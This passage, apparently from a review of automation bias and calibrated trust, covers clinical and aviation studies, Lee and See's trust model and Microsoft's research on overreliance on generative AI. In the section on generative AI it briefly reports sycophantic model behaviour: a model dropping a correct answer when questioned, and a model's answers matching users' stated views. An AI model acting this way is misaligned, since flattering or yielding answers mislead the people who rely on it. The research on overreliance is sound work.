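Goddard also pooled four studies that had a comparison group, which accounts for mistakes people would have made without the aid. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without an incorrect computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders. People with the computer output made an error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), and people without it in 172 of 407 (42%). After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that the computer output raised the risk of error by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 44%. By these figures, most of the errors people made after wrong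 advice would have happened without it.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes an older study of real patients whose electrocardiograms a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Goddard's thesis also reviews what makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice. She suggests trust may be the strongest influence. Doctors were more likely to accept an aid's advice when they had little confidence in their own diagnosis. Wrong advice had more effect when the aid displayed it prominently. Advice that described a problem seemed to cause fewer errors than advice that told people what to do. People relied on an aid more appropriately when it updated its stated confidence with each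 piece of advice. Goddard cites only one study each for several of these influences, and some of the studies come from outside medicine, so the results are better treated as leads for designers than as settled findings.

### Is the output hard to check?

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and found automation bias even in people with a single task, typically when the task was diagnosis and the aid's output was hard to check. Human factors researchers had usually thought it occurs only when people have several tasks at once.

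They call this difficulty verification complexity. A student in Skitka's flight experiment could check a directive by glancing at a gauge. A doctor who wants to check a computer's interpretation of an electrocardiogram has to interpret the electrocardiogram herself, which is the work the computer was meant to help with. Several easy checks across different tasks may together be as demanding as one hard check.

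This would explain why people with a single task did well in the 1993 monitoring experiment, where each check was presumably easy, but not in the mammogram studies, where judging a film is hard. Lyell and Coiera conclude that automation bias depends on cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands, and that a second task is only one source of that load. If so, Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based explanation would cover only some cases.

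The clinical evidence is limited. Few of the reviewed studies reported whether the errors differed significantly from those in a control condition, and diagnosis differs from monitoring in many ways besides the difficulty of checking.

An experiment published the same year makes the explanation less certain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested medical students on a simulated prescribing system whose alerts were correct, incorrect or absent. Correct alerts reduced omission errors by 38% to 47%, depending on the scenario, compared with no alerts. When the system failed to warn of a real danger, omission errors rose by 25% to 33%. When it warned of nonexistent dangers, the students made commission errors at rates of 52% to 66%.

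The experiment therefore produced both kinds of error familiar from aviation. But making the scenarios more complex, or interrupting the students, did not change how much automation bias they showed. If cognitive load were the main cause, we would expect these changes to have an effect. The complex scenarios and the interruptions may not have added enough load. Or the complex scenarios may have been harder to solve but no harder to check, since a drug reference can show whether two medicines interact however complicated the patient's history is.

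In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) recorded whether people consulted the drug references they needed. Like Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in their process-control study, they measured checking separately from errors. Fewer people opened the relevant references when they had incorrect decision support than when they had none, and those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors. Giving people a way to check is therefore not enough if the aid makes them think they don't need to.

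### Experience helps, but only partly

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

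| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists scored about the same when the suggestions were right, so testing them only with a reliable aid would show almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

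*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias that it found, but warns against applying the figures to practice. The system was not a real product, and its suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main set.

The comparison is also limited because the difference between ratings made with right and wrong suggestions combines the help from the right ones with the harm from the wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, for example, right suggestions would have raised their score by about 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40. The full difference of 60 points would then overstate the harm by half.

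Goddard's review found a similar pattern for experience. People who were new to a task were more likely to follow wrong advice, but in one study they also improved the most with an aid. Taking the aid away from novices would therefore prevent some errors but also remove many of their gains.

Experience with the aid may have the opposite effect to experience with the task. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can more easily recognise a wrong suggestion. But after years of using a program that seldom fails, a radiologist may come to think checking is unnecessary, as pilots can after many uneventful flights. PSQH notes that familiarity with technology can make clinicians doubt their own instincts. People usually gain both kinds of experience together. This may be why experience partly protected the radiologists, who were all new to the aid, but did not protect the pilots in Mosier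 and colleagues' 1998 study.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Clinicians also reject advice that is right. *Deciding with the machine* (2026), an article about nursing, describes a ward nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable when she examines them. After dozens of false alarms over several weeks, she dismisses the alerts by reflex. This alert fatigue is a clinical form of what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. David Lyell warned in The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* that clinicians who receive too many routine alerts may miss a critical one.

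Clinicians are right to override irrelevant alerts. If 95 of 100 alerts are irrelevant, a clinician who overrides exactly those 95 makes no mistakes. One who overrides all 100 misses every alert that mattered, yet has an override rate only five percentage points higher. Hospitals therefore cannot measure underreliance from override rates alone, and someone has to judge which alerts deserved a response.

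The mammogram program from the 2004 study shows how one aid can lead people both to ignore its alerts and to trust the absence of alerts. Alberdi and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the program marked about 90% of cancers, but in their own set it also marked 73% of normal cases. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. At those rates, the program would correctly mark nine of the cancers and also mark the films of about 720 healthy women. Only about one in 80 marked films would have a correctly marked cancer, so readers would soon learn to discount the marks. They would also learn that an unmarked film is almost always normal, because at most one of the roughly 270 unmarked films would show a cancer.

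A reader who draws these conclusions is not being careless. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can lead people to misunderstand why such errors happen. Organisations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. Moray and Inagaki's objection to "complacency" also applies here. However, errors have much more serious consequences here than in a laboratory, and a reader whose job is to examine every film cannot treat an unmarked one as already examined.

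Raising the program's threshold would produce fewer irrelevant marks but leave more cancers unmarked, and lowering it would do the reverse. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers who ran the 2026 eye-tracking experiment would rather have fewer missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also want to avoid adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. A vendor cannot meet both demands by adjusting the threshold, and would have to make the program better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

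## How does Lee and See's account of calibrated trust work?

Telling the readers in the 2004 mammogram study to trust the program more might have made them take its marks more seriously, but it might also have made them search unmarked films less. Lee and See argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what an aid can do, and explain how people come to trust an aid too much or too little. Their paper draws on research about trust between people and trust in machines, and several of its main ideas come from experiments on a simulated milk-pasteurising plant.

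### Experiments with a pasteurising plant

In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust machines much as they come to trust each other. She and Neville Moray later tested the idea in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), in which people ran a simulated plant and could work its pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the controller was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it made no difference to how well the plant ran. People used the controller more and monitored it less when they trusted it.

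Muir and Moray also found that when people lost trust in one function of an automatic component, they trusted its other functions less but didn't lose trust in separate components.

John Lee, the first author of the 2004 paper, ran four more experiments with a pasteurising plant for his doctorate under Moray. Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault lowered trust gradually over several trials. Lee and Moray's 1992 and 1994 papers from this work added that people's decisions to take over from the controller depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. People tended to take over when they had high self-confidence and low trust, and were more likely to leave the controller on when they had low self-confidence. Someone may therefore trust an aid and still not use it because she thinks she can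 do better.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how well trust matches an aid's capability, and resolution is how finely it distinguishes levels of capability. Lee and See add a third property, specificity, which can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts each function or mode of the aid separately, rather than having one level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, such as when fog makes a sensor less accurate, rather than reflecting only long-term changes.

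A user's trust can match an aid's reliability on average and still be wrong on every task. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time on routine tasks and 65% of the time on unusual ones, and its user meets both equally often. If she expects it to be right 80% of the time on either kind, her trust matches its average reliability but is 15 points too low on routine tasks and 15 points too high on unusual ones.

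How much this hurts her performance depends on how well she does without the aid. Suppose she is right 85% of the time on both kinds of task, knows this, and uses the aid whenever she trusts it more than herself.

| Her trust on routine and unusual tasks | What she does | Right on routine tasks | Right on unusual tasks | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | Does everything herself | 85% | 85% | 85% |
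| 90% and 90% | Accepts everything from the aid | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| 95% and 65% | Uses the aid for routine tasks only | 95% | 85% | 90% |

If her trust matched the aid's reliability on each kind of task, she would gain five points. If her trust rose to 90% on both, she would lose five, because she would then accept the aid's answers on the unusual tasks too. Resolution matters here only because her own accuracy lies between 65% and 95%. A user who was right 97% of the time should always work alone, and one right 60% of the time should always accept the aid's answer.

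Her trust figures do not show why she fails to separate the tasks. She may never have noticed that there are two kinds, in which case labels on the unusual tasks would help. Or she may know this but underestimate the difference, and then figures for past accuracy would help.

Treating trust as a percentage is a simplification. Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, but a score of five out of seven on a trust questionnaire does not correspond to any particular reliability. Researchers can ask people how often they think the aid is right, as Skitka did with her students, but in Lee and See's scheme the answer is a belief that underlies trust, not trust itself.

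### What people base their trust on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that. A driver might trust a navigation app because it has usually got her places on time (performance), she knows it uses live traffic reports (process) and its designers built it for cars like hers (purpose). If she hires a tall van, she should give the app's good record less weight, since its designers may not have considered low bridges.

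People can use one kind of information to infer another. If the driver knows where the traffic reports come from, she can guess that the app will do worse on remote roads before she tries it there. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile, whereas people who also understand an aid's purpose may keep trusting it after a failure.

The three categories come from Lee and Moray's 1992 paper and resemble the ability, integrity and benevolence that other researchers had found important to trust between people. Purpose is the weakest match, because a machine has no goodwill towards anyone. Lee and See answer that a machine still reflects its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to it, especially if it speaks.

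Some evidence supports comparing trust in automation with trust in people. In a 2000 experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person but was actually the same controller. Their trust fell quickly in both cases when the controller ran the pump badly. But trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when participants believed they were working with a machine. Lee and See suggest that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it with a machine.

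Muir expected trust in a machine to develop in stages, as in one theory of romantic relationships. People would first find the machine predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in it. In her experiments with Moray, however, faith came first. Lee and See explain that the participants had read what the automation was for before they saw much of its performance. In their view, trust depends on the information people have at the time and does not develop in fixed stages.

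Later results do not fit either order. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the pasteurising experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. The lead author, Jieun Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See), reports in her thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020), that dependability was generally the best predictor in two pasteurising experiments and one with a partly automated car in a driving simulator. These results count against Muir and Moray's finding more than against Lee and See's explanation, which could fit almost any order if people had the right information at the right time. To test that explanation, researchers would have to show one group the aid's record first and another group its purpose first, then compare the basis of each group's trust.

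### How trust forms

People can take in the same information by three routes, which Lee and See call analytic, analogical and affective. On the analytic route, they weigh the evidence and estimate how likely the aid is to succeed. On the analogical route, they rely on a category, a rule or a reputation, as when they trust an engineer they have never met because engineers have to qualify. On the affective route, they respond emotionally, feeling comfortable or uneasy with the aid, often before they can say why.

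Lee and See think that careful calculation is rare, even among experts, and that feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences feelings. They cite gambling experiments in which healthy people began to avoid risky choices before they could identify which choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but kept choosing badly. These experiments support the general claim that emotion guides decisions under risk, but they didn't involve trust in a machine, so they don't show how much emotion affects reliance on an aid.

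People respond more slowly to an alarm after it has given false warnings. In one experiment, a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this effect, although the alarm itself was no better. Lee and See also quote a boiler operator who used to judge the boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire. He felt uncomfortable when computerisation took him away from these signs, and his unease was reasonable because he had lost evidence about how the boiler was running.

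Appearance can also raise trust even when the aid works no better. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. In another, a formal photograph of the author made readers trust a research article more, while an informal one made them trust it less.

### From trust to reliance and back

In Lee and See's model, a person's trust in an aid combines with her other attitudes to form an intention to rely on it. These attitudes include how busy she feels, how much effort the aid takes to engage, how risky the situation seems and how confident she is in her own ability. If she relies on the aid, she sees how it performs and her trust changes accordingly, which affects her next intention to rely on it.

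Lee and Moray found that they could describe the change in trust with a first-order differential equation, in which the effect of a fault is largest at the start and then fades. In a simplified version, trust closes a fixed fraction *k* of the gap between its current level *T* and the capability *C* that the person observes:

new trust = *T* + *k*(*C* − *T*).

Suppose trust stands at 90%, the aid's reliability drops to 60%, and *k* is one third. Trust falls to 80% after one session, 73% after the second and 69% after the third. A higher *k* means higher temporal specificity, because trust adjusts sooner to changes in reliability. Lee and See report that Lee and Moray's own equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how people relied on the automation.

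The simplified formula leaves out several patterns in the research. Bad experiences affect trust more than good ones. A small fault with unpredictable results lowers trust more than a large but constant error, because people can learn to work around the constant one. Early failures also have a lasting effect, so an aid that begins badly and improves may earn less trust than one that begins well and gets worse. Some studies found that trust collapses below a certain level of reliability, but their estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, so a designer cannot assume that people will keep trusting an aid that is right 80% of the time.

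Researchers disagree about how fully trust recovers after a fault. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust began to recover even while the fault continued, but it did not return to its earlier level. Jieun Lee cites later studies in which trust recovered completely. In one of them, from 2019, drivers' trust in a partly automated car fell just after a fault triggered a request for them to take over, but it soon resumed rising.

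The loop can also sustain distrust. An operator who switches off a pump controller cannot see whether it has improved, so she has no reason to switch it on again. Lee and See use this to explain why similar people can end up behaving very differently. Someone who starts with slightly more trust uses the controller, sees it work and comes to rely on it, while someone who starts with slightly less leaves it off and never learns whether it works. Aids that only provide information are less prone to this, because a person can watch their output while making her own judgement.

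### Design advice

Lee and See describe their recommendations as tentative. The main ones are:

- Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust.
- Show how the aid has performed in the past, and how its performance depends on the situation.
- Show intermediate results in a form that users can understand, and simplify the way the aid works where possible.
- Explain the aid's purpose and the range of tasks it suits, in terms of the user's own goals.
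- Train people in how reliable the aid is, how it works, what it is for and which situations affect its performance.
- Check whether human-like features, such as a conversational voice, lead to inappropriate trust.
- Take account of gossip, workplace organisation and cultural differences, which affect trust independently of the aid's ability.
- Judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity, especially when the aid's performance depends heavily on context.

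The advice not to simply increase trust follows from the example above, where raising the user's trust on both kinds of task made her less accurate. This advice may conflict with commercial aims, because a company that sells an aid usually benefits when people use it more. A rise in trust among surveyed users is a good sign only if they had trusted the product too little before.

Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, whose abilities people can judge correctly. They suggest that a simpler, less capable aid may sometimes be better if people understand it. Suppose a complex aid is right 90% of the time, but nobody can tell where it will fail. A simpler aid is right 85% of the time, but it is always right on four fifths of tasks, and users can tell which tasks those are. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would do best to accept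 every answer from the complex aid and score 90%. With the simpler aid, she could do the remaining fifth herself and score 96%.

This works only because users can recognise the tasks on which the simpler aid is weak. If they couldn't, the complex aid's extra five points of accuracy would be worth having.

### When ability varies between similar tasks

The account suggests that trust may be poorly calibrated when a system does well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar. For example, a language model might be right 95% of the time about common drugs and 65% of the time about rare ones, but answer questions about both equally fluently. If nine in ten of a doctor's questions concern common drugs, the model is right 92% of the time overall. A doctor whose trust matched that figure would trust the model three points too little on common drugs and 27 points too much on rare ones. If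 she asked about rare drugs less often, the overall figure would be higher, and she would overtrust the model's answers about them even more.

The other routes to trust would not correct her, because both kinds of question belong to the same obvious category and the fluent answers probably give her the same feeling of confidence. Knowing how the model works might help if she realised that it had learned from text that seldom mentions rare drugs. Knowing its purpose would help less, because the developer may have intended it for questions of every kind.

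In the pasteurising experiments, people's distrust stayed with the faulty component, though it spread from one of that component's functions to another. A chat window has no visible divisions like those between a pump controller and other equipment, so one would expect a doctor who notices a model's errors about rare drugs to trust it less on common drugs as well. If she doesn't notice the errors, good answers about common drugs will raise her trust on rare ones. The account therefore predicts distrust if she finds the mistakes, overtrust if she doesn't, and poor resolution in both cases.

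Lee and See cite some evidence that people can learn finer distinctions. Training made air traffic controllers' trust more appropriate when a decision aid's reliability varied with the situation. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data. Training or informing users this way requires somebody to know in advance where the aid is likely to fail, or at least how often.

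### How much does trust explain?

Jieun Lee cites 1994 work by Victor Riley suggesting that risk and workload can have more effect than trust on whether people rely on automation or use manual control.

Lee and See report that later experiments replicated the 1993 finding about monitoring automation alongside other tasks. These experiments used experienced pilots and infrequent faults, which answers some doubts about the original. Lee and See suggest that having several tasks leads people to trust reliable automation too much. Parasuraman and Manzey explain the effect by attention, which doesn't require a change in trust, since a busy person may stop checking an aid that she trusts no more than before.

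In another experiment, people who took over the monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at catching failures after the automation resumed. It is again unclear whether they had come to trust the automation less or the manual work had got them used to looking at the display.

Reliance also depends on how people's trust in automation compares with their confidence in themselves. When a navigation aid made mistakes, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and used it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one. That may have been sensible, because people who know a city need less help. In a 1993 study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, however, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that reproduced their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. Showing such people accurate figures about the automation would correct their view of it but not their view of themselves,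 which might also be wrong.

Questionnaire answers can even suggest the opposite of what people do. In a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the failures of an automated system with constant reliability, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what an aid can do, and note that they are also better at judging other people's trustworthiness. This is possible, but Lee and See proposed it after seeing the result and called for more research. They also describe a study in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated ones.

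The most serious problem for calibration is that people can't learn from an aid's errors if they don't see them. The user in the earlier example has an aid that is right 95% of the time on routine tasks and 65% on unusual ones. Suppose she checks one answer in ten, always recognises an error when she checks, and assumes that every unchecked answer is right. In 100 unusual tasks the aid makes 35 errors and she finds three or four, so she concludes that it is right about 96.5% of the time. On routine tasks she concludes that it is right 99.5% of the time. She therefore sees a difference of about three points instead of 30, and would see none if she never checked.

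She could avoid this by counting only the answers she had checked. Her estimates would then be right on average, although ten checks per 100 tasks would leave them imprecise for some time. Some errors also become obvious without a check, as when a navigation app sends a driver to a closed road. The problem is worst where a wrong answer looks like a right one and its consequences come late or never reach the person who accepted it. Lee and See's model includes the beginning of this process, since people with high trust in an aid monitor it less and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Showing past performance would help only if someone else had checked the answers.

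In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir extended the account after reviewing 101 papers on trust in automation. As Jieun Lee explains, Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk, and on the person's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from the person's prior knowledge of the system and experience of using it.

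Their scheme answers some of the objections. It can explain why a busy pilot might trust an autopilot more than a pilot with time to spare does, even if both have seen it perform equally well. It also helps explain why a questionnaire about automation in general, which mostly measures disposition, may not predict how someone treats a particular aid.

The layers make the concept of trust less sharply defined. Lee and See treated workload and self-confidence as separate influences on the intention to rely, so that researchers would not mistake their effects for those of trust. If workload can also change trust, a researcher who sees a busy pilot stop checking the autopilot has to find out whether the pilot trusted it more or just had no time to look. The layers also don't solve the problem of missing feedback, because what a person learns about an aid while using it still depends on the errors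 they find.

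## What did the 2022 industry review of overreliance say, and on what evidence?

Passi and Vorvoreanu published their review of overreliance in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They worked in Aether, Microsoft's research and advisory body on AI ethics, and wrote for people who build AI products, whereas Lee and See had written for anyone who designs automation. Microsoft has since followed the review with a second one, a report on its own research and a procedure for product teams.

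### The 2022 review

In *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a 2024 talk about the review, Vorvoreanu said that she and Passi had identified the antecedents of overreliance (the conditions that come before it), its mechanisms, its consequences, and mitigations that had shown promise in research. She added that many of these mitigations can increase overreliance instead.

Passi and Vorvoreanu study overreliance mainly because it undermines human oversight. Policymakers and practitioners want people to supervise AI, which makes users the last safeguard when it fails, but users who accept wrong outputs cannot catch those failures. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators in 1983. She doubted that people could watch well for rare failures, whereas Passi and Vorvoreanu think designers should address the difficulty by helping users rely on AI appropriately.

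The review also gives companies a commercial reason to act, because errors caused by overreliance can make people lose trust in AI systems. This does not fully resolve the conflict between Lee and See's advice and a company's wish to see its product used more, because people lose trust only if they discover the errors. A customer who accepts a wrong answer and never finds out has no reason to leave, so a company that watched only for departing customers would miss much of the overreliance.

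The abstract describes the 60 or so papers only as coming from "different research areas". It does not specify how many came from aviation, clinics or recent experiments on AI advice, or whether they include work by Lee and See, Parasuraman or Mosier. It does not mention workload or monitoring over time, but the abstract is short, and the full review may still cover them.

Passi and Vorvoreanu define overreliance as users starting to accept incorrect outputs. This definition shows more clearly what changed, because it describes a commission error. In the mammogram studies, readers missed cancers because the program had not marked them. Those misses fit the definition only if the absence of a mark counts as an output.

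An academic review from the same year, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller's *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (2022), kept more of the older vocabulary. It describes a spectrum from "loafing" (extreme automation complacency or bias) to "opposition" (extreme distrust or aversion to algorithms). Complacency includes failing to check when an aid gives no alert, so the spectrum covers omission errors. A drawback of using a single spectrum is that a radiologist who ignores a program's marks but trusts it when it marks nothing would be at both ends.

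### What generative AI changed

The 2022 review had summarised research on systems such as decision aids and recommenders. In 2024, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 50 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and gave several reasons why appropriate reliance is harder to achieve with it:

- The same request can produce different answers, which confuses users and makes checking harder.
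- A model may abandon a correct answer when a user questions it. In their example, a model that has correctly located the Taj Mahal apologises when asked if it is sure and places it in Australia.
- Answers can depend on what users reveal about themselves. In one study, more than 90% of a model's answers to philosophical questions matched views that users had described when introducing themselves.
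- Models quickly produce large amounts of fluent text. Users have more to check, and often take the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs that it is accurate.

The middle two reasons matter most when someone checks an answer. A pilot who doubts a fire warning can look at other instruments, whose readings do not depend on what he thinks. A user who asks a language model to confirm its answer is consulting the same source again, and how she asks may change the reply. If she has already stated her opinion, the model's agreement is poor evidence that she is right.

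Passi and colleagues nevertheless recommend encouraging users to question outputs over several turns, citing research in which longer conversations helped people judge a model's answers. This advice is compatible with the Taj Mahal example if the user asks for something she can check, such as a source or a calculation. Asking only whether the model is sure may lead it to change a correct answer.

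The 2022 review also names three factors that affect overreliance: the user's expertise, the form of the interaction and the type of task. Its evidence on expertise is tentative. According to the review, experts may know enough to check an output, while novices will probably need more help and reminders. There is reason for this caution, since many of the pilots and radiologists in earlier studies accepted wrong advice in their own fields.

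On types of task, the review cites two studies. In one, college students accepted several incorrect suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, without reviewing them properly. In the other, people who used a language model as a ghostwriter for advertisements stayed close to its first draft, and their advertisements became less diverse. The second result may be a drawback of using a model, but it does not fit the usual definition of overreliance, because resembling other advertisements does not make an advertisement incorrect.

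The review covers three groups of remedies: explanations, expressions of uncertainty and cognitive forcing. It lists a model's critique of its own answer under both explanations and cognitive forcing, and cites the same experiment for both. In that experiment, such critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in summaries. The participants were evaluating the summaries, so the result bears on how well people find mistakes when they look, but not on whether ordinary users would look.

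### Judging reliance by strategy instead of outcome

Most studies judge reliance by its outcome, so accepting an answer is appropriate only if the answer is right. Passi and colleagues consider this approach ineffective for generative AI, because an answer may be partly correct, or nobody may know in advance whether it is right. They suggest that the "strategy-graded" approach of Fok and Weld (2023) may suit generative AI better. Under this approach, a person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's answers on tasks where she can expect it to do better than she would, and rejects them where she can expect it to do worse.

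Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 decisions, the AI would make about one error, and the person working alone would make 40,000. If she always defers to the AI, she accepts its one wrong answer, so her overreliance rate measured by outcome is 100%, even though no other policy open to her would do better. Grading her strategy instead correctly counts her choice as appropriate. It also provides the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki wanted when they objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency.

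That standard is harder to apply to a language model because a user needs to know how accurate the model is on the task at hand, and its accuracy may differ greatly between questions that look alike. Partly correct answers also remain a problem, since someone must decide what counts as success before estimating how often the model succeeds.

Passi and colleagues do not apply the approach throughout their own review. The two measures they explain, from Schemmer and colleagues (2023), depend on outcomes. They are the share of correct outputs that users accept and the share of incorrect outputs that they reject. The user in the opening section's example accepted 78 of 80 correct answers and rejected five of 20 incorrect ones, so she would score 97.5% and 25%. Reliance is optimal when both figures are 100%.

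Because that is difficult in practice, Passi and colleagues offer the simpler test of whether the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone. Skitka's students would narrowly have passed, because with the aid they responded correctly to more events than either the aid alone or students without it, but they also followed almost two thirds of its wrong directives. The test can therefore show that an aid is worth having while missing a great deal of overreliance.

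Their results count against the claim, made elsewhere in the 2024 review, that overreliance makes a person and an AI perform worse together than either would alone. Passi and colleagues cite one field experiment on knowledge workers for this claim. It may be true of some tasks, but that depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much it helps the person when it is right.

### Microsoft's own research and the 2025 framework

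By 2024 Vorvoreanu was leading a team from across Microsoft that worked on appropriate reliance, particularly for the company's assistant Copilot. Microsoft says the initiative aims to produce applied research, guidance for practitioners and specific interface designs. In her talk she reported three findings from the company's internal studies. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) turned barriers observed in several studies into three design goals in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*. These goals then became the core of Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a technical report issued the same year.

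| Finding Vorvoreanu reported | Goal in the framework | Examples of how to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people, even advanced users, think of generative AI as a kind of web search | Help users form a realistic idea of what the system can do and how it works | Introductions at first use, disclaimers |
| People are not inclined to verify outputs | Signal when to verify | Highlighting of uncertain words, confirmation dialogues |
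| Many people find outputs difficult to verify | Make verification easier | Sources and explanations that are easy to find |

The findings are plausible, but Vorvoreanu gave no figures for them in the talk, and the abstract of the 2025 report refers only to "multiple studies". Neither states how many people took part or how large the effects were.

Many existing products carry what she calls a "warning sticker", a notice that AI content might be incorrect. She thinks people have learned this, but the notice does not tell them that an answer might also be incomplete. She also questions the practice of citing sources as a research paper does, because the format suggests a rigour that the answer may lack and so may discourage people from opening the sources. The framework also warns that the mere presence of sources can increase trust.

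Vorvoreanu borrowed a comparison from her colleagues Eric Horvitz and Abigail Sellen, who argue that generative AI demands from ordinary people a vigilance once expected only of trained professionals such as airline pilots. She asked how designers could let people use generative AI safely with less mental effort than a pilot needs. The aviation experiments strengthen the case for such designs, since even trained pilots often failed to stay that vigilant.

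Under the framework, a product team first assesses the risk. The team considers what mistakes the AI makes, how often, and how easily users can spot them. It then considers what harm would follow if users accepted the mistakes, and which users are most likely to do so. People with little knowledge of AI, little expertise in the subject or high general trust in AI are at greater risk. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline that might result, such as one about a company that lost millions by relying on faulty AI data. The team then chooses mitigations and tests them with users.

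According to the questions about mistakes, rare errors may be harder to detect, which complicates any target for reducing overreliance. Suppose a product gives wrong answers to 20 of every 100 questions and users catch half of them. An improved version gives four wrong answers, but users have become less watchful and catch one. The overreliance rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that users accept, has risen from 50% to 75%, even though they now accept three wrong answers instead of ten. A team that reported only the rate would conclude that the better product was more dangerous. If it reported only the number of accepted errors, it would miss that users were checking less, which would matter if the three remaining errors were serious.

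Microsoft wrote the framework for products that ground their answers in a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results. It was not written for models that answer from their training alone, like the one that invented the lawyers' six citations. Grounded answers are easier to check because users can compare them with the source instead of having to find one first.

### Incomplete answers, workload and time

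Microsoft's definition of overreliance changed twice in three years.

| Document | What users accept | Cause named in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 review | Incorrect outputs | None |
| 2024 review | Incorrect outputs | Users overestimate the system or underestimate themselves |
| 2025 framework | Incorrect or incomplete outputs | Usually a design that makes errors hard to spot |

Because it includes the word "incomplete", the 2025 definition again covers many omission errors. If a model lists the risky clauses in a contract but leaves one out, a user who signs without noticing has overrelied under this definition. It was unclear whether the 2022 definition covered such a case, because every clause on the list might have been correct.

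The 2024 definition was narrower because it named a cause. It excluded someone who misjudges neither the model nor herself but accepts a wrong answer because she has no time to check it. Parasuraman and Manzey describe this as a typical way for complacency to occur. The 2025 wording avoids the problem by pointing to design. This brings it closer to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, where the fault begins with the people who build or install the automation.

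The 2024 review and the framework both discuss one part of workload, the mental effort of verifying an output, much as Lyell and Coiera did. But the framework's risk factors do not include other tasks that compete for the user's attention, the condition that produced poor monitoring in the 1993 flight simulation. A team could therefore test its product on people who had nothing else to do, find that they checked its output carefully, and release it to people who answer messages while they use it.

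The framework also has no step for finding out whether users check less after weeks or months of good results. Passi and colleagues observe in the 2024 review that people form lasting ideas about a generative AI system early, and that wrong ideas can erode trust over time. Parasuraman and Manzey described the opposite problem, in which each uneventful use makes users less likely to check the next time. A single usability session would not reveal this decline in checking.

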